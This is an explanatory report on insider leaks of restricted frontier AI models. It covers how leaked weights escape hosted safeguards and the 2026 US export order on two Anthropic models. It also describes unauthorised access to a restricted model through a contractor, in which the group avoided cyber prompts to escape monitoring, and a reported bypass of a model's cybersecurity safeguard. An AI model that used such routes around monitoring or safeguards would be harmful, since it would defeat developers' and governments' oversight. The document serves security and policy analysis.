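# Could an employee leak a restricted frontier AI model, and could the law stop its spread?

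## What a leak of model weights is

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that the finished model uses to turn an input into an output. A leak occurs when a copy of those numbers reaches someone whom the developer has not allowed to hold one. It may be deliberate or accidental, and may come from an intruder or an employee with a valid password. Leaks matter more than they used to because some developers now serve their strongest models only to approved users, and governments have begun to impose limits too. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two models. Both kinds of restriction rely on the developer to control who can use a model, but someone with the weights and enough hardware can run it without the developer.

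### Weights as a file

A large language model is essentially a long sequence of multiplications and additions. A program converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions are good, and the developer then saves them to disk, where they can be copied like any other file. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so a company can lose control of its weights even though none of its files are missing.

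*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes a model's weights as the combined product of the expensive parts of its development, namely computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such weights from scratch would require all of those inputs again. According to RAND, someone with a copy needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout that tells a program how to apply the weights, and the computing power to run it. RAND thought that a holder might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and in 2024 it put the price of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). That price doesn't show the cost of getting started. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,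 2026) points out that the largest downloadable models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run.

The size of the file follows from a short formula:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the learned numbers, and a byte is eight binary digits of storage. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte. At two bytes per parameter it takes up two terabytes, and at half a byte, 500 gigabytes. Developers and users often choose to store parameters at lower precision, using fewer bytes for each. This is called quantisation, and it causes some loss of quality.

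A terabyte is easy to store but hard to move out of a guarded network unnoticed. RAND counts the large size of frontier models among the things that make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a transfer of that size should stand out.

### An account and a copy

Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. They type into a web page or an app, which sends the text to a machine that the developer controls and returns the model's answer. This is called hosted access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, places it on a scale from fully closed models, which no outsider can use, to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

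The step on that scale that matters for leaks is the one where the file passes to someone else. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Every item depends on the user's requests passing through the developer's machines. Someone running a private copy sends the developer no requests, so the developer loses all these powers over that copy and may not even know it exists.

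Toh and Jain write about models that developers publish on purpose, but their argument also applies to leaked models because it depends on where the file is, not how it got there. If anything, a leaked model is worse. A developer who plans to publish can prepare, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or testing how the model behaves after hostile retraining. The developer of a restricted model may have skipped that work because it expected to keep control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about stolen weights, which would bring the risks of open release "potentially without any of the mitigations".

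Unlike leaked weights, leaked access to a hosted model can be revoked. In July 2025, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally published a private key, a sort of password for programs, that let anyone send requests to at least 52 models of Elon Musk's company xAI. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the employee's code was soon removed from the website GitHub, but that the key still worked. xAI could end this access at any moment by cancelling the key, but until it did so, anyone who had found the key could keep using the models.

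People often call a release of weights irreversible, which is true in the sense that the developer cannot eliminate every copy. The developer may well, though, succeed in making a leaked model harder to find. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real obstacle for casual users, but the sites cannot remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

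### Which safeguards go with the weights

Much of what restricts a model sits outside the weights file. Before a conversation starts, the developer can check who the user is, where they are, and whether they are on an approved list. During the conversation, filters can inspect prompts and answers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, are separate programs that do this in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Afterwards, slower monitoring can pick up patterns that the filters missed. If all of this fails, the developer can withdraw the model.

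These protections run on the developer's servers, separately from the weights, so a thief who copies the weights either does not get the protections or can leave them switched off. Anthropic says stolen weights could let people use its models "without deployment protections". Refusals trained into the model are part of the weights and are copied with them, but whoever has the file can train the refusals away, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns about the company's downloadable models.

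The developer also cannot force repairs on leaked copies. When somebody finds a new way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can patch the service for every user at once. Tse and colleagues observe that with downloaded weights an update works only if the people running the model choose to install it, and a person who obtained the file to escape the safeguards has no reason to. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model either, so it loses most of its ability to trace misuse to a particular user.

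Attackers still get past the safeguards on hosted models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But they have to keep getting past filters that change, using accounts that the developer may close. Someone with a copy of the weights faces none of these obstacles.

### Four things that the news calls a leak

News reports use "leak" for the loss of hosted access, source code, research secrets or weights, though the consequences differ greatly. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a 2025 commentary from AI Frontiers, argues that the unreleased models inside AI companies are open to theft. It cites a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications, a way into the databases of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the xAI key. These are fair evidence of weak security, but the commentary does not report that anyone obtained a model's weights in any of the three cases.

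The leaked xAI key gave strangers hosted access to the models. They could use the models for as long as the key worked, but only on xAI's machines and under whatever controls xAI ran there.

Source code is the human-written software around a model. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, in what the company described as a packaging mistake caused by human error. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the weights of the Claude model were not among the files. The exposed code was the "harness", the software that instructs the model how to use other tools and sets some of the rules for its behaviour. A competitor could learn from it, and a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed thought that it might help sophisticated attackers understand Anthropic's systems, but a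 harness cannot work without access to a model. Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) that people had copied the code across GitHub within hours, though it was a small amount of data to copy. At forty characters a line, it would come to some 20 megabytes, one fifty-thousandth of the terabyte in the example above.

Research secrets are smaller still. They are the methods a company uses to improve its models, and the intruder at OpenAI in 2023 obtained some. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes how they differ from weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of its staff, and some of the most valuable could be learned from an overheard phone call. A weight file gives "immediate, deployable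 capability", whereas a method gives the capacity to build better models, possibly for years, but only to someone who already has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The method may be more valuable than the weights to a rival laboratory or a foreign state, though a member of the public could do very little with it.

RAND wrote in 2024 that a model near the frontier of its day had already been "irreversibly leaked" at least once, and perhaps twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. These statements can both be right, because theft suggests that someone broke into the developer's systems or abused a position there, while a model can also leak when someone who received the file with permission passes it on. The absence of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none have happened, because a thief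 who wants to use a copy quietly has no reason to announce it.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with legitimate access to some of the developer's systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on tampered AI models, gives the usual reason for worrying about insiders, which is that they already have working credentials and know the systems, while an outsider has to get through the company's defences. The report also cites cases at Tesla and Google, but these concern code and trade secrets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise counts insiders among the most significant risks for the theft of weights.

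Some employees have access to the weights because they train the model or load it onto the servers that run it, but many more do not. RAND notes that most work with a model does not require the freedom to read the whole weight file, so a company can let its staff use the model through an interface that never hands the file over. Employees who work this way may know a great deal about the model and its makers, but their access to the file is closer to a customer's than to that of a colleague who trains the model. RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access is therefore less drastic than it sounds, because it takes a permission away from people who mostly have no use for it.

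Contractors are another group. They work on some of the developer's systems, often for a limited time, but are employed by another firm. A third group is the staff of partners, including the cloud companies in whose data centres many models run. A cloud provider's engineer may maintain the machines that store the weights, although the developer neither hired nor vetted that person. Other partner employees may have only a login. The government employee who published xAI's key, for example, had access to a key, not to the weights themselves.

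### From access to wide use

For a restricted model to end up in general use through an insider, five things have to happen:

1. Someone has access to the weights.
2. The file leaves the developer's systems.
3. The person who has it publishes it or passes it on.
4. Other people can run it.
5. The law fails to stop them.

The chance that the whole chain happens is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The 50 per cent figure is arbitrary, and the result is less reassuring than it looks. If someone takes a file in order to publish it, the third step is almost certain once the second has happened. The calculation also covers only one attempt, whereas a large developer has many insiders over many years, and only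 one of them needs to succeed.

A leak can also do serious harm without completing every step in the chain. An insider who sells the weights to one foreign buyer has completed the second step and, in a sense, the third. That sale might be a disaster for national security even if the public still couldn't download the model.

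## The US order of June 2026 on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two of its models. Export controls require a government licence before a listed item goes abroad or to a foreign person. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced such controls on access to an AI model. The order lasted eighteen days. It is the clearest example so far of what a government restriction on a model involves, and so of what someone with a leaked copy would evade.

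### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from wide release because of its hacking abilities, but unauthorised people used it in April.

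At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

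Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), published that day, the company objected that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

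Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, and that Lutnick had left Fable 5 out of the letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered "diversion risks", the chance that an approved recipient's access would end up benefiting someone else. Semafor had earlier reported American worries that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China.

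On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of partners. It limited the release at the government's request, without an order.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, with conditions, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

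### Two accounts of the safeguard bypass

Neither side disputes that the affair began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report. They disagree about how much the bypass mattered.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest statement of the government's case. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Anthropic did not address the alleged refusal in either of its public statements.

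Anthropic said the bypass had uncovered a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. By 30 June it had tested this claim. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic listed could reproduce the report's single example of code that exploited one of them. Anthropic also said no one had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

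The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of the severity better than the government's, although the tests were Anthropic's own and it had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic named the models, and the government published nothing comparable. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the problem. Some commentators suspected a political motive, because the administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

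The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also raises more false alarms on ordinary programming work. A stolen copy of the model would not have received it.

### The is-informed letter

Lutnick's first letter was what export lawyers call an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department, usually through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses these letters to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for something that no general rule restricts. The government does not publish the letter, and it takes effect immediately, whereas a new regulation would normally go through public comment first.

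Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Those letters applied to specific customers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick relied on two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026):

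- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that Act, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

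The second authority is an odd basis for a worldwide ban, since the provision concerns a limited set of countries. Lutnick applied it to people from every country, so a nurse in Canada came under the same licence requirement as a Russian intelligence officer. A possible defence is that a user in a friendly country can pass on a model's output or let someone else use the account. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but calls a licence requirement this broad unprecedented.

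The letter also applied to deemed exports. Under the regulations, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil has exported it to the country that person comes from. If an engineer from India on a temporary work visa reads a controlled design in San Francisco, the law counts this as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule, so the term covers fewer people than "foreign national", the phrase Anthropic and most newspapers used.

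### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's order depended on the claim that a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it over a network. The department had not made this claim before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the argument against it in detail. The argument starts from the definition of a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a merely theoretical chance of access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology to anyone. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't see the weights, the architecture or the code. Anthropic therefore seems to have released nothing to that person except the answer.

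Commerce's past practice supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the provider did not hand over the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence that BIS lacks the power, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that an agency already has.

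The government had at least two possible replies. The first relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model's abilities, giving access begins to look like transferring technology. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that a human wrote. Yet giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed export.

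The second reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that a model's answers might themselves contain controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which could include an answer about tools for cyberattacks. A company clearly does release an answer to the user who receives it. This seems to me the stronger of the two theories, but it fits the order badly. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, not a category of answers, and most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify a complete ban under this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not hold back the dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

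No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane). A future administration could therefore try the same legal theory again, and would face the same objections.

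The order has a much stronger legal basis where it covers the model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay is sceptical of the order in general but concedes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release. This holds even though the Trump administration declined to enforce the January 2025 rule that would have put certain weights on the control list. However, Anthropic's customers never received the weights, and the part of the order that shut down the service had the weakest legal basis.

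### Whom the order bound

Lutnick addressed his letters to Anthropic, and it was Anthropic that needed a licence. The effect on other people depended on which model they wanted and when:

| Period | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed for every foreign person, including Anthropic's own staff | The same |
| 26 to 30 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence still needed for every foreign person |
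| From 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Taken literally, the letters meant that for four days Anthropic could let a foreign engineer on its staff use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Probably no one intended this, and it suggests that officials were working quickly.

The staff rule is the part of the order most relevant to insider risk. The deemed-export rule applied most plainly to foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault, and that over time it would make foreign talent hard to recruit. It was also a poor defence against leaks because it sorted employees by citizenship and immigration status, so an American with permission to read the whole weight file could keep that permission.

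The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's AI policy, was worried about a different gap. In *Under the Radar* (America First Policy Institute, 2026), it argued that the world's best models are ones the public has not heard of. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and the institute estimated that in early 2026 these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and did not extend to successors or equivalents, so a foreign employee who could not use Mythos 5 might have been free to use a better model. The institute cited reports that a successor to Mythos had finished training in late June, outside the controls.

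The reports are weak evidence for that particular successor, but the general point follows from the wording of the letter. It matters for leaks because the company's most valuable file may not be named in any order. The institute proposed three remedies: bringing undisclosed models into the government's voluntary testing scheme, making companies give the government access to them, or having companies report regularly on what the models can do. Under any of these, officials would learn that a model exists, but an insider could still copy it.

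The order had the same limitation for the two models it did name. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay on servers in the United States, while access to their capability crosses the border. Lutnick regulated that access, but he did not change where or how Anthropic stored the weights, or how hard they were to copy. Anthropic could bring both models back a day after he withdrew the order because it had kept the weights throughout. If somebody had copied the weights before 12 June, they could have kept running the models during the eighteen days when Anthropic's paying customers had no access.

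The order could have indirectly improved security if Anthropic complied by revoking some foreign employees' access to the weights. For a while, fewer insiders would have been able to leak them. But the protection would have come from the company's ordinary system controls, which Anthropic could have tightened without an order.

### What the government asks of developers

The other federal measures of 2026 contain some provisions on security and staff, nearly all voluntary. Ten days before the first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a scheme in which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified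 test of their hacking abilities.

The order mentions insiders once, where it makes the government's access to a model subject to "insider-risk", confidentiality and cybersecurity requirements. These apply to sharing a model with the government and do not oblige a developer to vet its own employees. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing scheme for new models. Lutnick's licence requirement, which came soon afterwards, does not contradict this because he relied on a separate statute that section 3(c) left alone.

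The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump sent to national security agencies on 5 June, went further on staff. In it, he gave several officials, including the Secretary of War and the NSA director, 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The help may include vetting personnel, sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks and improving the security of data centres. Vetting is probably the most useful of these to a company worried about its own employees, since the government can draw on records that an employer cannot see. The duty falls on the officials, though, and a company can decline.

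In August the White House presented the detailed version of the testing scheme to leading developers but did not intend to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that during the 30-day review a model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interpreted "employees" as the developer's own staff. If she is right, this is the most direct restriction on insiders in any of these measures. But the restriction would last only a month, apply only to developers that had volunteered a model, and begin after employees had spent months building it. The scheme excludes open-weight models.

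The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: monitoring of each model during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The layers mainly concern what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and none, as Mascellino reports them, specifically requires companies to protect the weights or vet staff. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it was meant to replace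 the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

None of these later measures put a new licence requirement on a model. Anthropic's commitments of 30 June matter more than the accord, because Lutnick reserved the power to restore the controls in response to a breach.

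## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

Two months before the June order, a small online group used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks without Anthropic's permission. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, so an insider had given outsiders access to a restricted model. Anthropic says nobody obtained the weights.

Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other approved organisations. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because in tests the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) and written working code to exploit them.

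### What Bloomberg saw and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). It relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web, the group gave the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is better evidence because anyone can fake a screenshot, but a viewer still has to trust that the model answering is Mythos.

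The group's members used a private channel on the chat service Discord to look for information about unreleased models. They got into Mythos Preview through the contractor's work access, helped by information about Anthropic's practices that had leaked elsewhere. According to the source's account in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a post that reproduces long extracts from the Bloomberg article, the members then built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice them. The source said they wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, and claimed that they could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

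The account of what the group did with the model comes from the group itself, which had a strong incentive to sound harmless. Its caution doesn't reveal much about its intentions, because a spy who wanted to stay unnoticed might also have started with simple websites. But it does point to a weakness in monitoring, since a filter designed to detect attacks is unlikely to flag a request for a web page. An unauthorised user can therefore go unnoticed by making ordinary requests.

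In its first statement, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in August, in its regular report on the risks from its models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, describes an incident in April in which contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. (Data-labelling firms employ people to rate a model's answers or write examples for it to learn from.) The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The company reported that nobody had reached the weights and no customer data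 had been exposed. The summary does not mention Discord, but the dates and the vendor setting match closely, so this is almost certainly the same incident.

Anthropic has confirmed the central fact, that outsiders could use a model it had restricted. It has also partly supported the claim about other models, since the key gave access to more than one, though it is unclear from the summary whether the others were unreleased. The two accounts differ about the insider. Bloomberg's source described a person with permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work, whereas Anthropic described several contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key. The finding about the weights comes from Anthropic itself, but it is easy to believe because people who rate a model's answers don't need its weights.

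Anthropic's 90-minute response looks less impressive given that the model was exposed for two weeks and the company did not know for almost all of that time. Its first statement referred to "a report", which suggests that it may have learned of the problem from journalists.

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* pointed out that Anthropic had not given the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) access to the model, even though the agency protects critical computer systems in the United States.

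### The xAI keys

On 13 July 2025, a government employee accidentally gave strangers the same kind of access to xAI's models by publishing a key on GitHub, inside a program he had written. GitGuardian, which scans public code for exposed credentials, noticed the key first. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys then listed the models it opened, the newest of which xAI had created four days before. KrebsOnSecurity published the story the next day, shortly after xAI announced a Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million.

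In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had reported that an earlier leaked key had been usable for two months. That key gave access to models that xAI seemed to have customised for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter/X. The May report attributed the leak to an xAI employee, while the July report called the same person a worker at the Department of Government Efficiency.

Caturegli confirmed that strangers could have used the models with either key, but neither report identifies anyone who did so for their own ends. In the Mythos case, people outside the company did use the model, and they showed it to a reporter.

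### The suspected Chinese access

On 13 June, the day after Lutnick's first letter, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor, in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. He cited one unnamed person. It was unclear how the White House had learned of this, which organisation had used the model, or how it had got access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the Fable 5 bypass and the export controls. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China.

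Later reports pointed to an organisation that Anthropic had approved. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays a Washington Post account that cites two anonymous White House officials. They said Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for the government's approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling the government. While checking the additions, the White House found a South Korean telecommunications company that it suspected of links with China.

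Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom joined Project Glasswing in early June. Soon afterwards, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic complied immediately. This fits with what Anthropic's spokesperson said, because the request came days before the dispute over Fable 5 and officials made it without threatening export controls.

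SK Telecom denies having ties to China. Its business there had about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024 and has seven employees, and it sold its stake of more than 6 per cent in the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2009. The American concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive Chinese interests in semiconductors, energy and other sectors. But the chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received access to Mythos in the same expansion, so Anthropic evidently did not treat the parent's Chinese business as disqualifying.

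If the suspicion was based only on SK Telecom, nobody accessed Mythos without permission, and the dispute was over whom Anthropic should have approved. Semafor's source may have been referring to something else. But none of these reports contains evidence that anyone in China used the model, and they rely mostly on anonymous officials who had a controversial order to defend.

### Was it bound to happen?

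*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying that the April incident "was bound to happen". He reasoned that Anthropic had let in about 40 companies, so thousands of people probably had access, and every addition made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

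The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If each of n people has a small chance p of letting an outsider in, and they act independently, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that 3,000 people have access. If one person in a thousand would let an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 95 per cent. If it is one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Whether a leak was "bound to happen" therefore depends on this rate, which Lindner didn't give. People at one company also share training and computer systems, so their lapses tend to occur together, which makes a leak somewhat less likely than the formula implies for the same average p.

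The April case fits his argument badly because the insider was a contractor who evaluated models for Anthropic, not an employee of one of the 40 companies. The group would still have got in if Anthropic had halved its list of partners. As The Next Web put it, this was a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model.

Lindner's conclusion looks stronger, however, when the vendors' workers are counted. The August risk report, as rud.is summarises it, disclosed a separate failure: for nearly a year, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology had blocked nothing in the traffic from its human-feedback vendors. That traffic came from roughly 50,000 people vetted only by the vendors. Most of them may never have been near Mythos Preview. But if each of 50,000 people had even a one in ten thousand chance of causing a leak, at least one leak would be more than 99 per cent likely.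 A developer that counts only its named partners will miss most of the people who could give an outsider access.

On 2 June, Anthropic added another 150 organisations in 15 countries to its list, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). By Lindner's argument, this raised the risk considerably, though not necessarily in proportion to the number of organisations, because p is partly under Anthropic's control. For example, a company can give each user a separate credential that opens a single model, and cancel it when the work ends.

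Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China", but he offered no evidence. Anthropic took two weeks to notice a few hobbyists, which makes it more plausible that a careful intelligence service could also have gone unnoticed. This is a reason to look for such an intruder, but it doesn't show that there was one.

### Why the weights are a different case

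Lindner's argument does not apply directly to the weights, because his thousands of people had hosted access and could not have passed on the file. The risk of a weights leak depends on how many people can read the file. Far fewer people can, and Anthropic has been reducing their number. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in early April, in which the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

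The chance per person is probably lower as well. Someone can give away a key by pasting it into the wrong place, as happened at xAI, or by letting a friend try a new model. Copying a terabyte out of a guarded network is much harder to do by accident, and an employee who does it on purpose knows they could go to prison. Curiosity was apparently enough to motivate the Discord group, but it would rarely be enough to make an employee take that risk.

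A leak of the weights would have much worse consequences, though. Anthropic ended the group's access on the day it found out, but the same 90 minutes of work would have achieved nothing if the group had held the weights. A developer can tolerate an occasional leak of hosted access if it notices quickly, but it has to prevent every leak of the weights for as long as the model is worth stealing.

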